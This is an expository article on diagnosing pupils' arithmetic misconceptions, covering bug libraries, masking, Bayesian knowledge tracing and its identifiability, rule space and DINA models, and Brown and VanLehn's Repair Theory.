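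A longer sum, 350 − 184, separates all three explanations. Smaller-from-larger gives 234, writing N for 0 − N gives 174, and the correct answer is 166. The expected gain from this sum is 0.73 bits, hardly more than from 52 − 27, because a slip was already so improbable that testing for it adds little. The calculation doesn't account for a child having more chances to slip in three columns than in two.

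Xu and Yu show that this kind of near-tie can become an exact tie. If pupils slip equally often on every question, and a slip is equally likely to produce any of the other predicted answers, then all questions that fully separate the hypotheses have the same expected gain. The program they propose would then choose the question that scores lowest on a formula for mental effort, but they have not tested the formula on pupils. Expected gain can rank such questions only if the diagnostician knows which ones children find harder.

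Brown and Burton judged a whole test's diagnostic quality in a related way, by how completely it let BUGGY's decision tree separate the bugs. If pupils never slipped and all the hypotheses were equally common, a test's expected information gain would be the entropy of the groups at the ends of the tree's branches. Separating all 1,540 of BUGGY's single bugs and pairs would take log₂ 1,540 bits, or about 10.6. The digits a pupil writes can carry much more than one bit, but a tick or a cross carries at most one, so a teacher who recorded only marks would need at least eleven sums.

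In practice, finding the best question may not be worth the effort. Brown and colleagues wrote a routine for their game that worked out which bugs were still possible and looked for problems that would tell them apart. They discarded it as too slow, because a simpler routine that picked a varied set of problems did surprisingly well.

Since pupils slip, one good question is rarely enough. Xu and Yu derive a formula for the number of questions that guarantees a given accuracy. For three equally probable explanations and a pupil who slips on one question in ten, it gives six questions that fully separate the explanations for 95 percent accuracy. Three would be enough, because the pupil has a 97 percent chance of following their usual procedure on at least two of them. Both figures assume that the pupil's usual procedure does not change.

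Real pupils may not apply a misconception consistently. Webb, Herman and Cabello designed a language test in which each wrong choice pointed to one specific misconception about pronouns, so that a teacher could diagnose the misconception from the answer. They then compared pupils' choices on matched questions and asked pupils to explain them. Neither the choices nor the explanations were consistent enough to diagnose specific errors. Linking each wrong choice to a single misconception was not enough, because a pupil's answer to one question did not predict the answer to the matching question.

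### Bugs that hide other bugs

Pupils with several bugs cause a further difficulty, because the errors from one bug may disappear when another is present. Take a child who writes 0 whenever the upper digit is 0 and the lower one is larger, and who otherwise takes the smaller digit from the larger:

| Sum | Correct answer | 0 for 0 − N only | Smaller from larger only | Both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
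| 60 − 24 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| 513 − 47 | 466 | 506 | 534 | 534 |

In the first sum, the answer shows only the first bug. In the second, a child with only the first bug borrows from the 1 in the tens column. This turns the 1 into 0, which triggers the bug. A child with both bugs never borrows, so the 0 never appears and the first bug has no effect. On a test without zeros in the upper numbers, this child would give the same answers as one with only smaller-from-larger.

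DEBUGGY's stored list of bugs was meant to deal with this hiding. In *MADLab*, Scott (1995) proposed a broader idea called masking, in which there is "no simple relationship" between including a bug in a hypothesis and how well the hypothesis performs. Masking also covers bugs that make a hypothesis fit worse until another bug is added.

The invented pupil whose six answers DEBUGGY tried to match illustrates the difference. The correct procedure matches one of the six. Adding either the bug 0 − N = N or the bug of borrowing without taking one away raises this to three, and adding both raises it to five. Each bug adds two matches with or without the other, so neither masks the other. If smaller-from-larger replaces 0 − N = N, each bug alone still matches three answers, but the two together match only three.

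To measure masking, Scott recorded each hypothesis as a string of ones and zeros showing which bugs were present, and scored it for accuracy and simplicity. He then used linear regression to find the fixed contribution from each bug that best predicted the scores, and used the leftover variance as the measure of masking. If the score counts only matched answers, the leftover variance for the first pair above is zero. For the second pair, the best fixed contributions miss every score by half a match, so the leftover variance is 0.25.

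Scott applied this measure to students' errors in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. One set of errors, from two undergraduate tests at the University of Edinburgh, concerned how Prolog matches two expressions. The other, from a survey, concerned the order in which Prolog carries out a program. The amount of masking varied with both the questions and the students' answers, which suggests that a test designer can reduce masking by choosing different questions. Scott could not say how much each factor mattered, because his measure had no common scale.

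Scott also tested whether masking made diagnosis harder. A simple method called hill-climbing changes one bug at a time, choosing the change that most improves the score, and stops when no single change helps. Masking could make it stop too early, since the right diagnosis may require two changes that are each useless alone. Scott compared hill-climbing with more thorough methods, including, for the second set of errors, a check of every combination of bugs. Hill-climbing was good enough in the vast majority of cases. The problems were therefore too easy to show whether masking matters, and Scott suggested trying a subject such as spelling, where several kinds of knowledge contribute to each error.

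Well-chosen questions can expose some combinations of misconceptions directly. Xu and Yu give the equation (2*x* − 1)/3 − 2 = (*x* + 2)/3, whose solution is 9. Forgetting to multiply the standalone 2 by 3 gives 5, moving the 1 to the other side without changing its sign gives 7, and doing both gives 3. But a child with smaller-from-larger never borrows, so no subtraction problem can show whether the child would also borrow wrongly. That would show only after a teacher had persuaded the child to borrow.

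### What a good question cannot do

A question chosen to distinguish between the hypotheses on a list may not distinguish them from a hypothesis missing from the list. Suppose the child who wrote 33 for 50 − 23 then writes 35 for 52 − 27. Among the three explanations in the first table, smaller-from-larger now has a posterior above 99 percent. But a child who writes N for 0 − N and also borrows without taking one from the tens column would give the same two answers.

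The next sum might be 62 − 44, and this child would answer 28. Smaller-from-larger predicts 22, and the other two explanations predict 18. Since none of the three predicts 28, that answer has a likelihood of 0.01 under each, and the posteriors do not change. The diagnostician would still be over 99 percent confident in the wrong bug and would treat the 28 as a slip. If the list had included the pair of bugs with a prior of 2 percent, taken from smaller-from-larger's share, the pair's posterior would now be 79 percent.

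A diagnostician therefore also has to check whether any hypothesis on the list predicted the answer. The program Xu and Yu propose stops if none did and asks for more evidence or a teacher's help. This check would reveal that the list lacks the child's misconception when the problem is 62 − 44, but not when it is 52 − 27, because a listed hypothesis predicts the same answer there.

Other hypotheses give the same answer to every possible question. Brown and colleagues describe two addition bugs that both give 2357 for 298 + 169. In one, the child adds each column without carrying, then writes the number of carries needed at the front. From right to left, the columns give 7, 5 and 3, and the number of carries is 2. In the other, the child carries, but writes the carried digit to the left of the next upper digit instead of adding it. The carried 1 turns the 9 into 19, and 19 + 6 = 25, so the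 child writes 5 and carries 2. The carried 2 turns the 2 in the hundreds column into 22, and 22 + 1 = 23, which the child writes in front of the 57.

The two bugs give the same answer for any two numbers of equal length. Writing a carried digit in front of the next column's digit adds a multiple of ten to that column, which leaves its last digit unchanged and passes the whole count of carries to the left. A teacher can't tell the two children apart by setting more such sums, but might, while watching them work, see one child writing extra digits beside the upper number and the other keeping a tally.

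## Telling carelessness and guessing from missing knowledge

The calculations so far assume that the diagnostician knows how often pupils slip. In practice, a program has to estimate this from the same answers it uses to judge what pupils know. A pupil who gets a question wrong may lack the skill or may have been careless, and a pupil who gets it right may have guessed. The most common way to weigh these possibilities is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994 for computer tutors.

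### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing does not look for a particular bug. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or does not, and it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The model has four probabilities for each skill:

- L₁, initial knowledge: the pupil knows the skill before the first question.
- T, learning: a pupil who does not know the skill learns it from one question.
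- S, slipping: a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly.
- G, guessing: a pupil who does not know the skill answers correctly.

In the standard version, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) describes it, all pupils share the same four values, each skill is independent of the others, and pupils never forget a skill. Write Lₙ for the probability that a pupil knows the skill just before question *n*. The chance of a correct answer is then

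P(correct) = Lₙ(1 − S) + (1 − Lₙ)G

After the pupil answers, Bayes' rule gives a revised probability, L′ₙ:

- After a correct answer: L′ₙ = Lₙ(1 − S) / [Lₙ(1 − S) + (1 − Lₙ)G]
- After a wrong answer: L′ₙ = LₙS / [LₙS + (1 − Lₙ)(1 − G)]

The pupil may also have learnt something from the question, so the probability before the next one is

Lₙ₊₁ = L′ₙ + (1 − L′ₙ)T

Suppose L₁ = 0.4, T = 0.1, S = 0.05 and G = 0.2. A correct first answer raises the probability that the pupil knows the skill from 0.40 to 0.76, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.784. A second correct answer takes it just past 0.95, the usual threshold at which a tutor treats the skill as mastered and moves on. If the pupil then gets the third question wrong, there is a 55 percent chance that it was a slip. If the pupil had instead got the first question wrong, the chance of a slip would have been only 4 percent.

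"Slip" and "guess" have broad meanings here. When a child with the smaller-from-larger bug gets 54 − 31 right, the model has to count the answer as a guess. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, write that the guessing and slipping probabilities also include the effects of partial knowledge and speech recognition errors.

### One learning curve, several explanations

Joseph Beck and Kai-min Chang argued that pupils' answers cannot determine the four probabilities. For example, two invented classes both have a slip probability of 0.05 and a learning probability of 0.1. In class A, 40 percent of pupils know the skill at the start, and the others guess correctly 20 percent of the time. In class B, nobody knows the skill at the start, but pupils guess correctly half the time.

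| Question | Know the skill, class A | Know the skill, class B | Answer correctly, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.100 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.190 | 0.586 |
| 10 | 0.768 | 0.613 | 0.776 |

The last column is the same for both classes, however many questions they answer. To see why, average over all the pupils in a class. The formulas above then give

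P(correct on question *n*) = (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₁)(1 − T)ⁿ⁻¹

This curve starts a distance *b* = (1 − S − G)(1 − L₁) below its ceiling of 1 − S and approaches the ceiling at a rate that depends on T. Initial knowledge (L₁) and guessing (G) affect the curve only through *b*. In class A, *b* is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and in class B it is 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. More guessing can therefore make up for less knowledge, and infinitely many pairs of L₁ and G give the same curve.

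The choice between them matters to a tutor. After two correct answers, the probability that the pupil knows the skill is 95 percent under class A's values and 26 percent under class B's. Beck and Chang's own three sets of values had initial knowledge of 0.56, 0.36 and 0.01 and guessing of 0, 0.30 and 0.53, respectively. They calculated that pupils would need 24 practice questions to master the skill under the first set and 32 under the third. They concluded that even ten times as much data would not settle which set was right.

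### What each pupil's sequence of answers adds

Shayan Doroudi and Emma Brunskill replied ten years later that this was not an identifiability problem. Using an existing result about hidden Markov models, the family to which knowledge tracing belongs, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showed that the model is identifiable under mild conditions. The learning curve pools the pupils and throws away information about which answers came from the same pupil. Keeping the first two answers of each pupil together separates the two classes:

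| First two answers | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | 0.394 | 0.2725 |
| Correct, wrong | 0.106 | 0.2275 |
| Wrong, correct | 0.151 | 0.2725 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.349 | 0.2275 |

In class A, some pupils know the skill and usually get both questions right, while most of the others get both wrong. In class B, every pupil starts without the skill, so getting the first question right depends only on luck and does not help predict the second answer.

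*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* draws the same distinction between two models that share a name. One predicts the class average and has only three free parameters, while the other uses each pupil's own answers.

A short calculation shows how the second model recovers the fourth parameter. If the two answers were independent, the chance of getting both right would be the product of the two separate chances. The actual chance exceeds this product by

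(1 − T)*b*² × L₁ / (1 − L₁)

The learning curve already gives T and *b*, so the excess gives L₁, and G follows. For class A the excess is 0.394 − 0.2725 = 0.1215, and for class B it is zero. The method works if each pupil answers at least three questions and the following conditions hold:

- Some pupils do not know the skill at the start (L₁ < 1). Otherwise nobody ever guesses, and G could have any value.
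- Learning is possible but not certain (0 < T < 1). If every pupil learnt the skill from the first question, guessing and initial knowledge would affect only one answer and could still trade off.
- Knowing the skill changes the chance of a correct answer (G ≠ 1 − S). Otherwise the answers carry no information about knowledge.

Doroudi and Brunskill were therefore right about the mathematics, and Beck and Chang's conclusion holds only for averages. But an identifiable quantity can still be hard to estimate. In classes of thirty, about twelve pupils in class A and eight in class B would get the first two questions right, and chance could easily produce that difference. In classes of a thousand, the figures would be about 394 and 273.

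The problem in Beck and Chang's own data looks more like a shortage of evidence than a lack of identifiability. They used records from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read aloud to a computer tutor, and treated each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. Standard fitting implied that children would need 302 practices to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". Of these words, "bought" had the most readings in the records and "twist" the fewest, so the estimates became more absurd as the data became scarcer, but three words are too few to prove the point.

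To fix this, Beck and Chang gave each probability a prior based on earlier results and on what they considered plausible. The estimates for the three words fell to 24, 16 and 15 practices. Accuracy in predicting new answers barely changed, rising from 0.614 to 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The estimates of initial knowledge were better evidence that the priors helped. Children should already know common words, and how often a word appears in English text explained 16 percent of the variation in these estimates with the priors, but only 1 percent without them.

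Despite the dispute, Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) still refer in *StanBKT* to the model's "well-known identifiability issues" and recommend priors to help with them. Their software reports a distribution for each probability instead of a single best value, so a researcher can at least see when the data leave that probability uncertain.

Other researchers rule out implausible values before fitting the model. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, require that a pupil who knows the skill be at least as likely to answer correctly as one who guesses. They also require that a wrong answer never raise the estimate of what a pupil knows, even after allowing for learning. The second rule would exclude class B, where the estimate rises from 0 to 0.1 after a wrong first answer. But a class meeting a topic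 for the first time could be like class B, so the rule reflects a choice about how estimates should behave, not evidence about pupils.

### When the model itself is wrong

Doroudi and Brunskill thought the real problem was what they called semantic model degeneracy, in which the parameter values that best fit the data contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. They showed that this can happen when pupils learn in a way the model does not allow.

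Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, give a worked case. They simulated pupils who improve gradually, with no moment at which they suddenly acquire the skill:

P(correct on practice *i*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γ*i*))

Here θ is the pupil's starting ability, which averaged −2, and γ is the rate of improvement, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast learners. A fast learner of average starting ability has a 13 percent chance of answering the first question correctly and a 50 percent chance by the twentieth. For a slow learner with the same starting ability, the chance rises from 12 to 27 percent.

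They then fitted knowledge tracing to twenty answers from each of 200 such pupils. The model has only two levels of knowledge, so it treated the higher level of performance as "knowing" and counted the remaining errors as slips. The estimated slip probability was 0.45 for slow learners and 0.44 for fast learners, although nothing in the simulation corresponds to a slip. When the estimated probability that pupils had mastered the skill reached 95 percent, slow learners were getting 45 percent of questions right and fast learners 56 percent.

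Corbett and Anderson had seen a related problem with real pupils: weaker pupils did worse on the final test than the model predicted, even after they adjusted the probabilities for each pupil. The simulation shows that adjusting the probabilities may not help if the model has the wrong form, though it does not prove that gradual learning caused the problem with real pupils.

These are two different kinds of failure. With only the class averages, the data cannot determine whether pupils are like class A or class B. Testing a million more pupils would leave the same range of answers, and only a different kind of data or an outside assumption could narrow it. The slip probability in the simulation is a case of misspecification, where the true process is not among those the model allows. The data do determine an answer there, about 0.44, and testing more pupils would make that estimate more precise,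 but it would still describe carelessness that does not exist.

Misspecification can be harder to notice, because the fitting program returns one clear answer. A model of human choice that misdescribes people's irrationality can likewise lead to high confidence in the wrong goals. Sometimes testing a model's predictions outside the fitted data reveals the error. If the simulated pupils had kept practising, their accuracy would have climbed towards 100 percent, whereas a model with a slip probability of 0.44 predicts that it will level off at 56 percent.

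Real data can combine the two problems. In *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) built a model in which pupils gain knowledge through practice and forget each topic at its own rate. They fitted it to records from 25,000 users of the learning platform Junyi, covering 39 topics. The estimated forgetting rates had a correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, but this may not mean that pupils forget hard topics faster.

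The correlation hardly changed when they shuffled the order of each pupil's answers, even though forgetting depends on order and time. A single forgetting rate for all topics predicted answers as well as separate rates did. When they simulated pupils who forgot every topic at the same rate but practised on the real schedule, the estimated rates still had a correlation of 0.72 with difficulty. Only 2.4 percent of the real answers came after a gap of a day or more, so the records contained little evidence about forgetting, and the "forgetting rate" mostly reflected how often pupils got each topic wrong. The slip probability from ordinary knowledge tracing also mostly reflected this, with a correlation of 0.795.

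Kostanian and Beklaryan proved, for two topics, that their model becomes identifiable if pupils have rest periods and practise each topic separately at varying intensity. In simulations without noise, they recovered the true values exactly. Pupils rarely follow such a schedule unless a teacher sets it, so collecting more ordinary records would not be a substitute.

### Placing inconsistent pupils in a rule space

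Knowledge tracing follows one skill at a time and cannot distinguish a child who has a bug from one who simply doesn't know what to do. Bug libraries can make this distinction, but they work poorly for pupils who apply a faulty rule inconsistently. In 1983 the psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka proposed rule space, a statistical method for classifying such pupils.

Rule space turns each pupil's set of right and wrong answers into a point with two coordinates. The first is ability, which comes from item response theory, a family of models that predict a pupil's chance of getting each question right from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The second, ζ (zeta), measures how unusual the pattern of answers is for someone of that ability:

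ζ = Σ(*Pⱼ* − *xⱼ*)(*Pⱼ* − *P̄*) / √[Σ*Pⱼ*(1 − *Pⱼ*)(*Pⱼ* − *P̄*)²]

*Pⱼ* is the pupil's chance of getting question *j* right, *P̄* is the average of these chances, and *xⱼ* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pupils who miss easy questions and get hard ones right have a high ζ. Here are three invented pupils, with chances that fit a pupil who gets three sums right:

| Sum, easiest first | Chance of a correct answer | Pupil 1 | Pupil 2 | Pupil 3 |
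|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Second | 0.8 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Third | 0.6 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Fourth | 0.4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fifth | 0.2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Sixth | 0.1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| ζ | | −1.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Pupils 1 and 2 have the same score, but only pupil 2's answers are unusual. A child who borrows even when there is no need might produce a pattern like this. Pupil 3 follows the same rule but slips on the third sum. Pupil 3's lower score implies lower ability, which changes the chances in the second column, but ζ is still 4.0 after recalculation.

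Each faulty rule has its own point, which a researcher finds by working out the answers the rule would give. Pupils who follow the rule but sometimes slip form a cloud around that point. To classify a new pupil, the program compares the pupil's distance from each rule's point, allowing for the spread of each cloud and how common each rule is. It can therefore classify pupils who don't match any rule exactly.

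The drawback is that rule space ignores the digits pupils write, so children who follow different faulty rules but get the same sums wrong would share the same point. A child with the smaller-from-larger bug may also look like an ordinary weak pupil, because the bug causes errors on the harder sums.

### What a test must contain to reveal several skills

Tatsuoka also proposed the Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it does not. Several later models use the Q-matrix, including DINA (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate").

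For each question, the DINA model distinguishes pupils who have all the required skills from those who lack at least one. Pupils in the first group answer question *j* correctly with probability 1 − *sⱼ*, where *sⱼ* is the question's slip probability. Pupils in the second group answer correctly with the guessing probability *gⱼ*. The model estimates these probabilities and the share of pupils with each combination of skills from a class's answers.

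Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly when this is possible, assuming that the Q-matrix is correct and that every combination of skills occurs among the pupils. The test must meet three conditions:

- For each skill, at least one question requires that skill alone.
- At least three questions require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two columns of the remaining Q-matrix are the same.

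Subtraction illustrates the reason for the first condition. If every question that requires borrowing across a zero also requires ordinary borrowing, a child who can't do ordinary borrowing will get all of them wrong apart from lucky guesses, so the test cannot show whether that child understands what to do with the zero.

Gu and Xu illustrate the third condition with a test of ten questions on two skills. One question requires only the first skill, one requires only the second, and the other eight require both. The eight joint questions help identify pupils who have both skills but cannot distinguish pupils who lack the first from pupils who lack the second. This leaves four equations for five unknowns. Using data from 100,000 simulated pupils, they found two solutions that fitted equally well. The guessing probabilities for the two single-skill questions were 0.20 and 0.20 in one solution,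 and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other. Their theorem implies that replacing one of the joint questions with another question on the first skill alone would remove the ambiguity.

Tests that researchers use can fail these conditions. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes Tatsuoka's well-known data on subtracting fractions, from a test with 20 questions and eight skills. Only three of the questions require a single skill, but Gu and Xu's first condition calls for at least eight such questions. The DINA model therefore cannot recover the share of pupils with each of the 256 combinations of skills, however many pupils take the test.

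Whether a test fails also depends on what a researcher wants to learn from it. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) gives conditions for recovering the Q-matrix and everything else together, and these again include a single-skill question for each skill. *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (2026) shows that some tests without such questions can reveal the Q-matrix and the slip and guessing probabilities, but the questions are still needed to find how many pupils have each combination of skills.

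A Q-matrix can meet the conditions and still be wrong. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applied the three conditions to 2,000 Q-matrices that language models had helped to produce, and treated agreement with a reference matrix separately. For example, a Q-matrix might record that 63 − 29 requires borrowing when some pupils solve it by counting up from 29. The DINA model would treat their correct answers as lucky guesses, and data from a larger class would only make the wrong estimate of the guessing probability more precise.

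## Why the same student makes different errors: Repair Theory

Bug libraries and knowledge tracing both assume that the fault in a pupil's arithmetic stays the same from one sum to the next, apart from slips and learning. VanLehn describes a third-grader who did not fit this assumption. On a subtraction test, the pupil got the first four sums right, which needed only ordinary borrowing. The next two required borrowing from a zero. In the fifth, the pupil crossed out the zero, took nothing away from it and carried on. In the sixth, the pupil gave up on borrowing and took the smaller digit from the larger in the units column. A program that looked for a single bug could explain either answer, but would have to treat the other as a slip.

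Repair Theory, which Brown and VanLehn published in 1980, traces both errors to the same gap in the pupil's knowledge. They had set out to explain why children have the bugs they do and not others. At first they made up a plausible explanation for each bug, but they soon had several for every bug and no way to choose between them. They wanted a small set of principles that would generate all the real bugs and no others.

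### From a missing step to a wrong answer

The theory starts from an incomplete procedure. Brown and VanLehn wrote correct subtraction as twelve rules and deleted one at a time. Deletion was a convenient way to list the incomplete procedures that children might have, whether they had forgotten a step, misunderstood it or not yet reached that lesson.

Suppose the missing rule tells the child to borrow when the upper digit is too small. In 438 − 162, the child writes 6 in the units column and then comes to 3 − 6. The only rule left for this column is to subtract the lower digit from the upper one, which the child knows is impossible. This is an impasse, a point where a person cannot continue because their procedure is incomplete.

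A computer program would stop here, but a child taking a test usually improvises a step, called a repair, to get past the impasse. Brown and VanLehn thought children choose repairs using heuristics that would work in many subjects. A child can skip the step, give up on the sum or swap the two digits. A child can also go back to counting, and reason that someone who has three apples and gives away six has none left.

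The table shows the answers these four repairs give for 438 − 162, where the correct answer is 276. The last column is for a child with a different gap, who takes one from the hundreds but does not add ten to the tens, and so still faces 3 − 6.

| Repair | Does not know to borrow | Takes one away but does not add ten |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the column | 3_6 | 2_6 |
| Give up on the sum | 6 | 6 |
| Swap the digits | 336 | 236 |
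| Go back to counting | 306 | 206 |

The middle column contains two familiar bugs. Swapping the digits produces smaller-from-larger, and going back to counting produces the bug of writing 0 instead of borrowing. Earlier catalogues listed these as separate errors, but in Repair Theory they are two responses to the same difficulty.

The theory assumes that repairs are independent of impasses, so a child can try any repair at any impasse. Sometimes one repair leads to another impasse. In the third-grader's sixth sum, the first impasse was having to take one from zero. The child backed up to the units column, reached a second impasse because the upper digit was still too small, and swapped the digits. Brown and VanLehn never saw a bug that needed more than three repairs.

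### Critics and absurd bugs

Nobody had ever seen a child write 2_6 for the reason in the table, and experts judged that no child ever would. Brown and VanLehn called such procedures star-bugs, after the asterisk that linguists put before an unacceptable sentence. A good theory must not generate them. If star-bugs didn't count against a theory, a program that listed every conceivable procedure would score perfectly, because its list would include every real bug.

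To rule out some of the absurd procedures, the theory includes critics, which are checks that reject a repair if the result looks wrong. Children presumably learn these from worked examples, where an answer never has a gap in the middle, a column never has two digits in its answer, and nobody reduces the same digit twice. The check for gaps rejects 2_6, but it also rejects 3_6, and some children do leave a gap when they don't know how to borrow. Brown and VanLehn accepted that the theory would miss this real bug so that it would not predict the absurd one.

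A critic can also cause an impasse. Some children borrow across a zero by changing it to 10 but forget to reduce the 10 to 9. In 504 − 108, the tens column then becomes 10 − 0, and they have to fit a two-digit answer in a single column. A child who writes the 10 there anyway gets 3106.

Another restriction on deletions is that a general rule cannot be deleted if the rule for a special case of it remains. Without this restriction, the theory would predict a child who can borrow from a zero but not from any other digit, and who answers 3075 − 1298 with 2787 instead of 1777. Such a child is hard to imagine, because teachers cover ordinary borrowing first.

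However, experts are sometimes wrong about what is absurd. ACM's designers, for instance, ruled out one step as implausible, but some children do take it.

### Why a child might borrow from the leftmost column

Pupils with the bug Always-Borrow-Left take one from the leftmost column of a subtraction problem, wherever the borrowing starts. The bug is moderately common. VanLehn found it in six of 375 pupils with bugs, and Buswell had listed it as a bad habit in 1926. Brown and VanLehn could explain it informally in 1980, but their theory could not yet generate it. VanLehn later added an account of how children learn from examples, which could generate the bug.

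All the textbooks these pupils used introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. The child sees the teacher take one from the 6, which is in both the next column to the left and the leftmost column. The example doesn't show which of these facts matters. VanLehn hypothesizes that the child cautiously remembers both, and learns to borrow from the column that is both next to the current one and leftmost.

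This works for every two-column sum. In 365 − 109, though, the next column contains the 6 and the leftmost contains the 3, so no column fits the description and the child is at an impasse. VanLehn gives three repairs:

| Repair | Working | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the condition that the column is next to the current one | Take one from the 3 | 166 | Always-Borrow-Left |
| Drop the condition that the column is leftmost | Take one from the 6 | 256 | Correct |
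| Skip taking one away | Add ten to the 5 only | 266 | A bug in which the child takes one away only when borrowing into the second column from the left |

A child can therefore get the right answer without knowing how to borrow in a three-column sum. A teacher who saw 256 would reasonably move on, but the child might write 166 for the same sum the next day.

One pupil used all three repairs on a single test paper, across twelve sums that involved this impasse. The pupil added ten without taking one away on the first three, borrowed from the correct column on the next two, and borrowed from the leftmost column on the last seven. VanLehn also had to assume slips on four of the twelve, which weakens the case because an account that allows three repairs and frequent slips can fit many different test papers.

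The order of the answers is harder to explain away. Three answers of one kind, two of another and seven of a third can be arranged in 7,920 orders, only six of which keep each kind together. If the pupil had used each repair the same number of times but in random order, the chance of such blocks would be 1 in 1,320. The pupil seems to have kept each repair for a while before changing it, unless something about the later sums favoured borrowing from the left.

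### Remembering a repair, or inventing a new one

Brown and VanLehn suggested three things that a child might do with a repair:

- Keep it for the rest of the test and then forget it. The child has one bug on this test and may have a different one on the next.
- Commit it to long-term memory. The child may still have the same bug months later.
- Invent a new repair at some or all of the impasses. The child then switches between bugs during a test, which Brown and VanLehn called tinkering.

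The first of these leads to bug migration, in which one bug replaces another over a short time without any teaching in between. Their first reaction to signs of migration in their data was, in their words, "shock and disbelief", because bugs in computer programs don't change until someone fixes them.

Together, the three strategies allow a child's errors to be stable for months, stable for an hour or not stable at all. Although Repair Theory allows all of these patterns, it can still be tested because it requires bugs that replace each other to be different repairs of the same impasse.

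A child solving 904 − 237, where the correct answer is 667, has to borrow from the zero. One repair is to leave the zero alone and take one from the 9. The child then takes one from the same digit again to borrow for the tens column, and writes 577. Another repair is to add ten to the 4 without taking one from any other digit, which gives 677. Under the theory, the same child could therefore write 577 on Monday and 677 on Wednesday.

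The borrow-from-zero bug, BUGGY's most common diagnosis, gives 767. The child changes the 0 to 9 but forgets to take one from the 9 in the hundreds column. The child never gets stuck, so there is nothing to repair. The theory therefore predicts that neither of the other two bugs will turn into this one, even though all three concern the same zero. A child who went from 577 to 767 without teaching in between would be evidence against the theory.

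### How many pupils had stable bugs

In 1982 VanLehn published a study of how long pupils keep their bugs. He later summarised the results by school grade, and the last column below gives the pupils who remain:

| Grade | No bugs | Stable bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Fourth | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Fifth | 60% | 13% | 27% |

The fall in stable bugs, which VanLehn attributes to older children knowing the correct procedure, must have another cause as well. Among pupils who were not free of bugs, the share with stable ones also fell, from 60 percent in the third grade to 44 percent in the fourth and about a third in the fifth. Most pupils still having trouble in the fourth and fifth grades were therefore inconsistent. The figures do not show how many of them were switching repairs and how many were guessing or careless.

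When VanLehn retested pupils, those who had kept one bug throughout a test often had the same bug two days later, and some had it six months later. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn (1985) writes that the 1982 study confirmed the prediction of bug migration. He has also written that he and Brown made this prediction before anyone had found evidence of migration, but their 1980 paper already mentions anecdotal evidence and gives an example of two bugs that had changed into each other.

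Stable bugs turned out to be harder to explain than unstable ones. In VanLehn's version of the theory, a repair gets the child past the impasse but leaves the underlying procedure unchanged. A child with a stable bug would have to choose the same repair every time, for months, with no memory of having chosen it before. VanLehn rejected the explanation that these children know only one repair, because some stable bugs involve two impasses with a different repair at each.

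VanLehn suggested in 1987 that a child who repairs an impasse may generalise from the result as if it were a teacher's worked example. For instance, a child who has borrowed from the leftmost column a few times may conclude that this is where to borrow, and add that faulty rule to the procedure. On this account, an unstable bug becomes stable when the child learns from the repair. VanLehn called most of this speculation and had not yet built it into a program.

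### The price of a better fit

Brown and VanLehn's version of the theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were known bugs, one was correct subtraction, ten were plausible bugs that nobody had seen, and one was absurd. A child following the absurd procedure could borrow perfectly, even across zeros, but would only ever do the units column.

In September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs. By December, researchers had found five or six more of them in pupils' work (the paper's figures differ by one). These later discoveries are better evidence than the 16 matches, because Brown and VanLehn could not have adjusted the theory to fit bugs that nobody had seen yet.

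But the catalogue contained 89 bugs, and the theory left out more than three-quarters of them. One omission was 0 − N = N, in which the child borrows normally except when the upper digit is zero. Deleting a single rule can't produce this bug, because without the borrowing rule the child couldn't borrow normally anywhere else, and with it the child would never reach an impasse at 0 − N.

Brown and VanLehn found a way to generate it. Instead of deleting a rule, they made the child get stuck whenever a certain condition held, such as the upper digit being zero. They chose nine of these conditions by trying out different ones on a computer and keeping those that matched the most bugs. The results improved on one measure:

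| | Original theory | With the nine conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures generated | 33 | About 180 |
| Known bugs among them | 21 | 43 |
| Share of the 89 known bugs | 24% | 48% |
| Correct procedures | 1 | 10 |
| Absurd procedures | 1 | Unknown |

Brown and VanLehn refused to adopt the extension, even though it doubled the number of bugs they could explain. Nothing in the theory implied these nine conditions rather than nine others, and they considered the conditions as ad hoc as a list of the bugs. If a new bug had turned up, they could have added a tenth condition to cover it. Only 24 percent of the procedures in the extended theory were known bugs, compared with 64 percent in the original.

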